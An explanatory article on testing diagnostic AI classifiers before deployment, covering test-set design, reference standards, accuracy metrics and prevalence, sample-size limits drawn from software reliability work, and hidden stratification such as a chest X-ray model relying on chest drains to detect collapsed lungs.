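# Testing a Diagnostic AI Before Deployment: Failure-Mode Analysis and the Limits of Test-Set Accuracy

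## Diagnostic classifiers and what a test score measures

A diagnostic classifier is a computer model that takes patient data, such as an X-ray, an MRI scan or blood results, and outputs a score or label for a disease. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, list four uses: screening, triage, second reading and confirmatory testing. The output can be a probability or a grade. ADNEX, a model for women with an ovarian tumour, estimates the probability that the tumour is malignant, which helps a surgeon choose between a conservative and an advanced operation. The mdprostate software marks suspicious areas on a prostate MRI and grades them on PI-RADS, the five-step scale radiologists use, where 5 is the most suspicious.

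A missed cancer delays treatment and a false alarm can lead to a needless biopsy, so a hospital wants evidence about a classifier before relying on it. The usual evidence is accuracy on a held-out test set, a set of labelled cases that the developers kept out of training. Failure-mode analysis looks for the particular conditions under which a model repeatedly goes wrong. How much it adds depends on what the test score already covers.

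### Training, tuning and testing

A developer starts with a large collection of labelled cases, such as scans marked as coming from patients with or without cancer. In each round of training, a neural network, the usual kind of model for images, produces a score for a scan. A formula called the loss function measures the gap between the score and the label, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how to adjust the network's internal settings to shrink that gap. After many rounds, the scores match the labels. The network learns whatever combination of pixel patterns best reproduces the labels, without anyone writing a rule for what a tumour looks like.

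A good score on the training cases proves little, because a large network can memorise them. Developers therefore divide their data, usually into three sets, as the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* describes. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the tuning set to compare versions of the model and adjust its settings. Ideally, they should use the test set only once, on the finished model, because every earlier look is a chance to fit the model to those cases. Many machine-learning papers call the tuning set a "validation set", which can mislead doctors into reading it as proof that something works. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) discourages the word for that reason.

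Training and test sets must be separated by patient, not just by image. Two images of the same person resemble each other, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the model may answer correctly from memory. This separation is sometimes hard to check. *Hybrid ConvNeXt–Vision Mamba with Hemispheric Difference-Aware Attention and Bioinspired Optimization* reports splitting 2,501 images by case number to develop a stroke classifier, and running the final model on the test cases only once. However, it could not be confirmed that different case numbers meant different patients.

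Researchers also decide what share of the patients in a test set have the disease. *A Data Set and Deep Learning Algorithm for the Detection of Masses* describes a collection of layered breast X-rays from 5,060 patients, of whom 89 (1.8%) had cancer. A purely random draw of 418 test patients would have included about seven with cancer, too few to measure much. The researchers put 30 patients with cancer in the test set, so 7.2% of its patients had cancer, against 0.9% in the training set.

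### Where the labels come from

A test set needs an answer key, which Tejani and colleagues recommend calling the "reference standard" rather than the more common "ground truth", because the assigned labels may themselves be uncertain.

The cheapest labels are diagnoses that software extracts from the reports doctors wrote at the time of the scan. Researchers can also pay experts to read the images again. Tissue labels cost more because they require a biopsy or surgery, and follow-up takes years. Test sets often mix these sources. *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) used scans from 360 men. For 48 of them (13%), surgeons had removed the prostate and pathologists could examine the whole organ. Another 251 (70%) had some type of biopsy. The remaining 61 (17%) had no biopsy, and the researchers counted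 them as free of significant cancer based on at least three years of follow-up. Where pathologists disagree about a slide, *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests using a consensus of several experts, extra laboratory tests or, if available, what later happened to the patient.

*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI for detecting inflammation at the root tips of teeth. In 33 of them, the label was a person's reading of the same image the model received, and in one more the label's source was unclear. When labels come from such readings, a model reported to find 90% of lesions has found 90% of those the reader saw. Lesions that do not show up on the radiograph are not counted. Readers also differ from one another, and in one large comparison two specialists disagreed on 22% of teeth.

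Alkhattab and Bokhary also found one family of commercial software that had been tested against both kinds of label. It detected 92.3% of lesions when the labels came from two people reading the same radiographs, and 47.9% when they came from separate three-dimensional CT scans that two specialists had read blind. The two studies covered different patients and very different numbers of teeth (60 and 339), so the gap cannot be attributed to the labels alone, as Alkhattab and Bokhary acknowledge. Still, a gap this large is a good reason to check the reference standard before looking at the score.

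### Four counts and the numbers made from them

Once every test case has a label and a model output, almost all the remaining work is counting. In *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI*, Ferreira, Thomas and colleagues (2026) ran mdprostate on scans from 959 men at a Norwegian hospital, with biopsy as the reference standard for clinically significant cancer. If a grade of 3 or more counts as a positive result, the men fall into four groups.

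| | Significant cancer | No significant cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software positive (grade 3–5) | 758 (true positives) | 81 (false positives) | 839 |
| Software negative (grade 1–2) | 72 (false negatives) | 48 (true negatives) | 120 |
| Total | 830 | 129 | 959 |

Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the standard formulas, and each is one cell divided by the total of its column or row:

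- Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags: 758 / 830 = 91.3%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears: 48 / 129 = 37.2%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that really have the disease: 758 / 839 = 90.3%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that really are healthy: 48 / 120 = 40.0%.

Accuracy in the narrow sense is the share of all cases that the model gets right, here 806 / 959, or 84.0%. The hospital's radiologists scored 85.9%. Calling every man positive would have scored 86.5%, because that is the share of these men who had significant cancer. A single percentage can therefore make a test look better than it is or hide its weaknesses. Under STARD, the main reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, papers should include the whole table. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy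 studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extends STARD to AI. However, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of software that classifies children's breathing sounds, found many studies that gave too few numbers to reconstruct the table.

### Operating points and the AUC

The four counts depend on the operating point the user chooses, which is the score threshold above which the model reports disease. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Ferreira and colleagues' data give three choices of operating point.

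| Positive from grade | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.3% | 37.2% | 72 | 81 |
| 4 | 88.1% | 42.6% | 99 | 74 |
| 5 | 72.7% | 71.3% | 227 | 37 |

Ordinary laboratory tests behave the same way. Monaghan and colleagues give the example of a blood marker for prostate cancer, adjusted for gland size. Raising the cut-off from 0.08 to 0.15 lowers sensitivity from 98% to 72% and increases specificity from 16% to 57%.

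The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, so no statistic can determine it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give an example using ADNEX in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. A surgeon who performs advanced surgery whenever the estimated chance of malignancy reaches 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated. Clinicians from different countries gave reasonable thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%.

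Researchers use the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare models without choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the Norwegian scans, the software reached 0.739 and the radiologists 0.763, a difference that chance could easily explain.

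The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the model's AUC at 0.91 but put every woman far below the 10% threshold for advanced surgery. They add that there is no AUC above which a model counts as useful.

### The effect of prevalence

Sensitivity uses only the diseased column of the table, and specificity uses only the healthy column. Predictive values use both columns, so they change with prevalence, the share of people who have the disease. To see how much, suppose a clinic runs a hypothetical classifier with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 10,000 people.

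| | Half have the disease | One in a hundred has it |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 5,000 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 4,750 | 95 |
| People without it | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Of these, flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Positive predictive value | 4,750 / 5,000 = 95% | 95 / 590 = 16% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. In the second, healthy people so outnumber the sick that a 5% error rate among them produces five times as many flags as the disease does. (A negative result, on the other hand, becomes more trustworthy, right 99.9% of the time instead of 95%.) The general formula is:

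positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

This explains how mdprostate could have a positive predictive value of 90% with a specificity of only 37%. A man in that group had an 86.5% chance of significant cancer before the test, and a positive result raised it to 90.3%. The same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 43% among Twilt and colleagues' patients, 34% of whom had significant cancer. The same problem arises within the breast X-ray collection, where the invented 95% classifier would have a positive predictive value of about 60% on the test set, which has extra cancers, and about 25% across all 5,060 patients.

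These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patient population changes. Monaghan and colleagues treat this assumption as adequate for most purposes but note exceptions. A threshold that works well at one hospital can work poorly at another.

### Kinds of study

An internal test uses held-out cases from the same source as the training data. External validation uses cases from a hospital or population that supplied no training data. For example, ADNEX was developed on patients recruited up to 2012, and researchers tested it on 894 women recruited from 2015 onwards. A reader study compares the model with doctors on the same cases. In Twilt and colleagues' study, the AI system alone had an AUC of 0.947, and 61 doctors reading without it averaged 0.882. In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on live patient data while clinicians do not see its output.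 *AI as an intervention* recommends this step before any experiment on care. A randomised trial randomly assigns patients or clinicians to care with or without the model and compares the results.

Comparisons with doctors must account for operating points. On the Norwegian scans, the software missed more cancers than the radiologists (72 against 33) but raised fewer false alarms (81 against 102), so it is unclear which did better. One remedy is to hold one kind of error equal. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* reports such a comparison from PI-CAI, the international project that produced the system Twilt and colleagues tested. With specificity fixed at 57.7% for both, the AI detected 6.8% more significant cancers than the radiologists.

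Internal tests are by far the most common, at least in the dental literature that Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed. Of the 44 studies, 35 tested on a split of their own data, 5 identifiably used data from outside the developing institution, and 4 reported no held-out test.

### What a held-out score establishes

If researchers draw test patients at random from the same pool as the training patients and keep them out of training, the share of test cases the model gets right is a fair estimate of the share it would get right across the whole pool. Memorising the training cases cannot account for the score, and researchers can calculate its margin of error. The sensitivity estimate for the Norwegian scans comes from 830 men and has a 95% confidence interval of 89.2% to 93.2%. The specificity estimate comes from only 129 men, and its interval is wider, from 28.9% to 46.2%.

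There is also reason to expect the classifier to perform about as well on further cases of the same kind. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, write that one can generally assume a model will work well within the range of its training data. When the test cases come from a different hospital, the accuracy estimate applies to that hospital's patients instead.

The score is an average, and it applies to cases that reach the model by the same route as the test cases and are labelled the same way. For mdprostate, those cases are men whom doctors referred to one hospital on suspicion of prostate cancer, and who had both an adequate MRI scan and a biopsy there. In other men like these, the software should flag about nine in ten of the significant cancers that a biopsy would find.

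## The argument from a high test score to safety, and its five premises

A test score measures how often a model errs on a set of cases. The model's safety depends on what its errors do to patients, so a hospital that infers safety from a high score relies on further assumptions.

### What safety means for a medical device

Manufacturers of medical devices, including diagnostic software, manage risk under an international standard known as ISO 14971. The current edition is ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). Its main terms build on one another:

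- Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
- A hazard is a potential source of harm.
- A hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people or property face a hazard.
- Severity is a measure of how bad the consequences could be.
- Risk is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm.
- Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk.

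Suppose a classifier labels a chest X-ray as normal when it shows a tumour. The wrong output is the hazard. The hazardous situation begins when a doctor relies on that output and sends the patient home, and the harm is that the cancer spreads before anyone finds it. If a radiologist spots the tumour the same afternoon, the error has probably not harmed the patient.

Accuracy measures how often a model is wrong, not how much harm its errors cause. Two models that each miss 30 of 1,000 cancers both have a sensitivity of 97%, even if one misses only slow-growing tumours and the other only aggressive ones. If delayed diagnosis kills 1% of patients with a missed slow-growing tumour and 30% of those with a missed aggressive one (both figures are invented), the first model's misses cause 0.3 deaths on average and the second's cause 9. A third model that missed 60 slow-growing tumours would be less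 accurate than either, but its misses would cause 0.6 deaths on average, far fewer than the second model's.

In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) separately counted the more dangerous errors, those that confuse benign and malignant conditions. Their model sorted skin images into seven diagnoses, three malignant and four benign. Adding a second program to catch and correct the dangerous errors reduced them by 34%, while the share of images with exactly the right diagnosis rose only from 79.2% to 83.5%. The model still confused benign and malignant conditions in 9.6% of all images, and it confused two benign conditions or two cancers in another 6.9%. Even this count gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm over a harmless mole.

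The same problem affects comparisons with doctors. Liu and colleagues note that 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, such as not searching the whole image or searching less carefully after finding one abnormality. A model does not make those mistakes, so if it has the same error rate as a radiologist, it must make different ones. Patients can therefore have different outcomes even when the model and the radiologist are equally accurate.

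ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not say what level is acceptable. In the final draft of its guidance on machine learning, ISO (2026) distinguishes these criteria from the performance criteria a model must meet in testing. A model can meet its performance target and still pose an unacceptable risk.

### The five premises

Suppose a developer reports a sensitivity and specificity of 95% on a held-out test set, and a hospital concludes that the model is safe for its patients. The conclusion depends on five premises:

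1. The test set holds enough of the cases that matter, including rare ones where a mistake does serious harm.
2. The average reflects performance on every important group of patients. Hidden stratification, meaning poor performance on an unlabelled subgroup, can sit behind a good average.
3. The model earned its score from features that hold elsewhere, and not from shortcuts, which predict the label in the data at hand but are not signs of the disease.
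4. The clinic resembles the test conditions. Differences between the two are called dataset shift.
5. Correct outputs lead to correct decisions. Doctors may dismiss a correct warning, and automation bias may lead them to accept a wrong output that they should have questioned.

If any of these premises is false, the model may still be safe, but the score is no longer a good reason to think so. If all five are true, the hospital can predict roughly how many errors the model will make on its patients, but it must still decide whether the resulting harm is acceptable.

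A hospital can reduce the evidence it needs by making a narrower claim. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends explicit claims, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. "Safe for breast screening" is a very broad claim, and much harder to test than "flags at least 90% of cancers in women over 50, on this type of scanner, with a radiologist also reading every scan."

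### How many cases are enough

The best possible test result is no misses. Let p be the model's true miss rate, the share of all diseased cases of this kind that it would miss. If the test has n diseased cases, drawn at random and independently, the chance of no misses is (1 − p)^n. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, apply the same probability model to aircraft software, where the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

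To find the highest miss rate that remains plausible after a perfect result, set the chance of that result to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to 3/n.

| Diseased cases tested, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate | Misses per 10,000 diseased patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
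| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 149 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A model that finds all 200 cancers in its test could therefore still miss 1.5% of cancers in use. The true rate may well be lower, but if it were above 1.5%, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect result. A single miss among the 200 would raise the bound from 1.5% to 2.3%.

When measuring how often the AI misses disease, n includes only diseased cases. The breast X-ray test set has only 30 cancer patients, so even if the AI missed none of them, a miss rate of 9.5% would still be plausible. At the full collection's cancer rate of 1.8%, a random sample would need about 170,000 patients to include 3,000 with cancer.

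The same arithmetic applies to other kinds of AI testing. If a system's true failure rate is 1%, testers need 299 trials to keep the chance of wrongly passing it below 5%, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which deals with tests for harmful AI behaviour. The paper adds that testers can work out the required number before they start, and that running that many trials is often feasible for failures that are not too rare.

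The new ISO guidance gives manufacturers little help with this calculation. According to NSF's review of the published version, *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the guidance names the choice of sample size as an issue but does not develop it.

### Rare cases

Suppose one in 2,000 cases belongs to a rare subtype of the disease. A random test set of 5,000 cases will contain 2.5 of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is (1 − 1/2,000)^5,000, or about 8%. If there are twenty such subtypes, the chance that at least one is absent is about 82%.

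A few examples hardly help. If the test set contains three cases of the subtype and the model gets them all right, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. The model could fail on most patients with this subtype and still have a reasonable chance of passing. If it got all three cases wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points, too little to notice.

Bringing the bound for this subtype down to 10% takes 29 cases, all answered correctly. A random sample would need about 58,000 cases to supply that many, and about six million to bring the bound down to 0.1%. It takes far less work to decide in advance which rare cases are dangerous and collect them deliberately, for example from specialist hospitals, but someone has to think of the subtype first.

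### Tests that resemble one another

The calculations above assume that the test cases are independent, meaning that, for a given miss rate, the model's result on one case does not change its chance of getting the next one right. Real test cases often share a scanner, a hospital or a labelling team, so two hundred similar scans may provide little more evidence than twenty varied ones.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied this problem for software that had passed every test. They found that assuming that the tests are independent can make the assessment extremely optimistic. Using a nuclear plant's protection system as an example, they included doubts about independence in the analysis and calculated more cautious bounds.

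A perfect result can also occur because the inputs happened to be easy or because the answer key failed to register real failures, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out. The second explanation is a serious possibility when the labels are readings of the same images, because if the reader and the model both miss a faint lesion, the test counts the model's answer as correct. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem. A few failures early in testing can make a later run of successes more convincing, because they show that the cases do not all pass or fail together.

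### The argument from software reliability

Engineers had a version of this debate decades ago, about software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what testers can conclude when a program runs for a long time without failing. They assumed a constant failure rate and a tester with no prior opinion about what it was. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of lasting another t hours is then:

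t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. By similar reasoning, a classifier that found all 200 cancers in a test has about an even chance of finding all of the next 200.

This limit is severe when the requirement is strict. A common target for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. A tester starting with no opinion would need to watch a system run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to give it an even chance of running another billion hours without failure. Butler and Finelli similarly calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would take on average about 1.1 million years to fail with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

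Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence, such as the developer's track record, could fill the gap. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, which is encouraging but far too low for an aircraft. They also considered mathematical proofs, which apply to a formal description of the system and may not cover what happens in the real world. Combining several kinds of evidence helped, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

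In reply, Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but accepts that this is unlikely to be practical in every case. Other researchers have responded by trying to draw cautious conclusions from limited evidence. For example, Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate worst-case probabilities that software will keep working without failure.

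In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their original argument and rejected the common reading that it set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect. They added that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt with such tests is whether the testing equipment and the answer key are trustworthy.

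Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, their million-year wait shrinks to 16 days for a system that receives one input a month. A diagnostic classifier resembles such a system, since a computer can work through years of stored scans in a short time. However, Butler and Finelli also pointed out that testers must determine whether each answer is right. For a scan, that can require a biopsy or years of follow-up, so testing is limited by the number of labelled patients rather than by computer time.

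Diagnostic models also face much looser requirements than aircraft. Nobody expects a classifier to miss fewer than one cancer in a billion, and showing a miss rate below 1% for a common cancer takes only about 300 cases. The old argument therefore does not show that testing diagnostic models is hopeless. It applies most strongly to rare and dangerous subtypes, which have too few cases to show that the miss rate is acceptably low.

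Engineers who cannot prove that a component is reliable enough can design the system to depend on it less. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which plant designers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, a hospital can have a radiologist read every scan as well. This protects patients only if the radiologist catches the model's errors, which depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

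### Would a larger test set solve the problem?

A larger test set reduces random error, which comes from chance in which cases are sampled. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so four times as many cases halve it. If a hospital is concerned about a common disease and its test set is small, adding cases may be exactly what it needs.

Selection error, however, comes from how cases reach the test set, so collecting more cases in the same way does not reduce it. For example, a hypothetical model might find 95% of ordinary cancers but only 40% of an aggressive subtype. Suppose the subtype makes up 10% of cancers in the clinic but only 1% in the test set, perhaps because patients with it are often too ill for a standard scan. The model's expected sensitivity is then 94.5% in the test and 89.5% in the clinic.

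With 1,000 cancers in the test set, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 93.0% to 95.9%. With 100,000, it would run from 94.3% to 94.6%. Both intervals exclude the true figure for the clinic, but the larger study looks more convincing. Real test sets can have the same problem. Adding more men with both a scan and a biopsy to the Norwegian prostate study would not show how the software performs on men who did not have both.

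If researchers know how their test set differs from the clinic, they can correct for it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a method for test cases that do not follow the distribution expected in use. Testers divide the cases into classes and weight the results by how often each class is expected to occur in practice. Here, that gives the correct figure of 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%.

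The correction works only for differences that researchers have noticed, and only if each class has enough cases. A test set with 1,000 cancers would contain only about ten of the aggressive subtype. If the model found four of those ten, its true sensitivity for the subtype could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Once researchers know which cases to count separately, a larger test set collected in the same way would narrow that range. If the test set has no cases of the subtype, researchers can't weight its results to correct for the difference.

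### What a low score proves

Poor results are easier to interpret. If a model misses 30 of 100 randomly drawn cancers, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from 21% to 40%. If the labels are right, the model is failing on patients of this kind at the tested operating point. A hospital that sees such patients can decide not to rely on the model for them without knowing whether it would do well elsewhere.

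Lowering the threshold may reduce the misses, but a low AUC limits how far it can drop before there are too many false alarms. Suppose some threshold gave 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A random diseased case would score above it 90% of the time, and a random healthy case would score below it 90% of the time. The diseased case would score higher in at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of such pairs, so the AUC would be at least 0.81. If a model's true AUC on these patients is 0.70, no threshold can give it 90% on both measures.

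A low score cannot support a claim that a model is safe, but it does not prove that the model would harm anyone. The errors might be minor, doctors might catch them, or the test set might consist of unusually difficult cases. Investigators can also use each confirmed miss to look for similar patients and check whether the model fails on them too.

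## Averages that hide groups of patients on whom the model fails

A single diagnostic label usually covers several kinds of case. "Lung cancer" includes solid tumours and hazier, partly solid ones, as well as tumours near the centre of the chest and tumours near its edge. They look different on a scan and can need different treatment. If a test set labels them all "cancer", the score doesn't show whether the model misses one kind far more often than the rest. This problem is called hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) measured it in three collections of X-rays.

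### How the average hides a weak group

Overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the sensitivities for each subtype:

overall sensitivity = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here w is a subtype's share of all diseased cases and s is the model's sensitivity for that subtype. A common subtype has a large w, so its sensitivity largely determines the result.

Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, imagine a cancer of which 5% of cases are an aggressive subtype and the rest grow slowly. Doctors and a model both have a sensitivity of 95%. With 1,000 cancers, the counts could look like this:

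| | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing cancers found, of 950 | 901 | 940 |
| Aggressive cancers found, of 50 | 49 | 10 |
| All cancers found, of 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |

The model misses 40 of the 50 patients for whom a delay matters most. This pattern is plausible because a model trained in the usual way is trained on few examples of rare, dangerous diseases, and its loss function weights every missed cancer equally. Doctors, by contrast, spend a lot of effort learning to recognise these diseases.

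The worst case for any group is that all the model's misses fall within it. If the overall sensitivity is S and the group makes up a share w of the diseased cases, the group's sensitivity could be as low as 1 − (1 − S)/w, or zero if that number is negative. With an overall sensitivity of 95%, a group with half of the diseased cases must have a sensitivity of at least 90%. For a group with a tenth of them, the minimum is 50%, and for a twentieth it is zero.

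### Collapsed lungs and hip fractures

The best-known real example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air gets into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a reproduction of CheXNet, a chest X-ray model, using ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He then recorded which cases in the test set had one.

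| | All collapsed lungs | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Sensitivity at 50% specificity | 94% | 99% | 85% |

About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a chest drain, which meant doctors had already found the problem and begun treating it. Those patients were at almost no risk from it. The model did worst on the untreated cases, which can be fatal. It had probably learned a shortcut, using the drain itself as evidence of a collapsed lung.

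The published figures are slightly inconsistent. If the two groups were compared with the same scans of patients without a collapsed lung, the overall AUC would also be a weighted average, which is 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, but the published value is 0.87. The comparison scans may have differed, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but both measures show a gap in the same direction.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but its sensitivity varied with the location of the break.

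| Location of the fracture | Cases | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the head of the thigh bone (subcapital) | 169 | 98.7% |
| Through the neck of the bone (cervical) | 81 | 91.1% |
| Through the bony bumps below the neck (pertrochanteric) | 319 | 99.7% |
| Below those bumps (subtrochanteric) | 29 | 95.7% |

Weighting these four sensitivities by their case numbers gives 98.1% again. The model misses nearly one in eleven cervical fractures, but they lower the average by only about one percentage point.

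The radiologist also classed 38 of the fractures as subtle, and the model found 90.0% of these. It therefore missed subtle fractures at about five times the overall rate, and these are the fractures a doctor is most likely to want help with. Because there were so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 96%. The drops in sensitivity for subtle and cervical fractures were both statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large. However, the AUCs for these groups did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, so researchers who compared only AUCs could have missed the problem.

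### Why a model does worse on some groups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give four reasons why a model may fail on a group of patients: the group may have few training examples, its labels may often be wrong, its visual signs may be subtle, or its cases may lack a spurious correlate (a shortcut such as the chest drain).

The researchers tested the effects of rarity and bad labels on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 60,000 everyday photographs with 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. A model trained only on the broad labels was over 30 percentage points less accurate on some narrow classes than on the broad classes containing them. When the researchers removed 75% of the dolphin photographs from training, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%. When they gave a quarter of the mountain photographs a random wrong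 label, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%, while accuracy on the broad class fell from 87% to 82%.

Medical labels can also be less accurate for some conditions than for others. MURA is a collection of limb X-rays that radiologists labelled "normal" or "abnormal" during routine work. A later review found that they had marked 92% of the images with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease (worn joints). A model trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for worn joints. Poor labels and faint visual signs probably both contributed to the lower figure. The researchers doubt that this weakness would harm patients, because worn joints are rarely an urgent finding.

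Metal implants were the rarest of the three abnormalities examined, and the original labels had missed 15% of them, compared with 8% of fractures. The model still did best on implants, with an AUC of 0.98, presumably because metal is bright and easy to see on an X-ray. The number of training examples is therefore not enough to predict where a model will fail.

### Three ways to find weak groups

One approach is to list the subtypes before testing, label them in the test set and calculate a score for each. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this schema completion. A professional body could agree on one list for every developer to use. However, the method misses subtypes that nobody thought to list, and new treatments or diseases can make the list outdated. The test set must also include the information needed to identify each group, as *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating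 artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* points out.

A complete list of subtypes can be impractically long. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon mention a set of skin images with more than 2,000 diagnostic categories. They suggest focusing on subtypes that are both dangerous to miss and likely to be hard for the model. For example, the developer of a collapsed-lung detector would have to report its results on patients without chest drains.

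Reviewers can also look through a model's errors for patterns, which is how the radiologist discovered the drain problem. This takes less work than labelling every subtype, and it can reveal groups that nobody expected. But it depends on a person noticing the pattern. A rare subtype might account for three misses among hundreds, and a reviewer could easily overlook it even if the model had failed on every patient who had it.

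Clustering automates part of the search. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before it produces a score, and similar images tend to get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm uses these numbers to sort the images into k clusters, assigning each image to the cluster with the nearest centre. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried two to five clusters and looked for two with very different error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A person comparing the two clusters would have a good chance of noticing the difference.

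Clustering failed on MURA. Worn joints made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, so the clusters did not reveal the model's main weakness. Clustering cannot separate patients whose images the network represents similarly, and someone still has to work out what the patients in each cluster have in common.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used a newer clustering method on 22,281 X-rays to test a model that detects enlarged hearts. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across 15 clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded information such as age or sex. The comparison somewhat favours clustering, because the method sorts images partly by the model's own scores. In the worst cluster, the model called nearly every image positive. The researchers could not fully explain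 several other clusters.

### A collapsed-lung model without the weakness

In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested Annalise CXR, a commercial program trained to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays, including chest drains. Three specialist radiologists labelled the 2,557 test examinations. The researchers examined four groups for whom the task might be harder: patients without a chest drain, patients without fractures, patients without air under the skin, and patients who were not upright during the X-ray.

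For simple collapsed lungs, the AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without a drain. For tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form in which trapped air pushes the heart and nearby structures sideways, it was 0.997 overall and 0.998 without a drain. The largest drop was for simple collapsed lungs in patients who were not upright, with an AUC of 0.968. The researchers had defined a drop of more than 0.05 as clinically significant, and the confidence interval for this group extended to a drop of 0.030.

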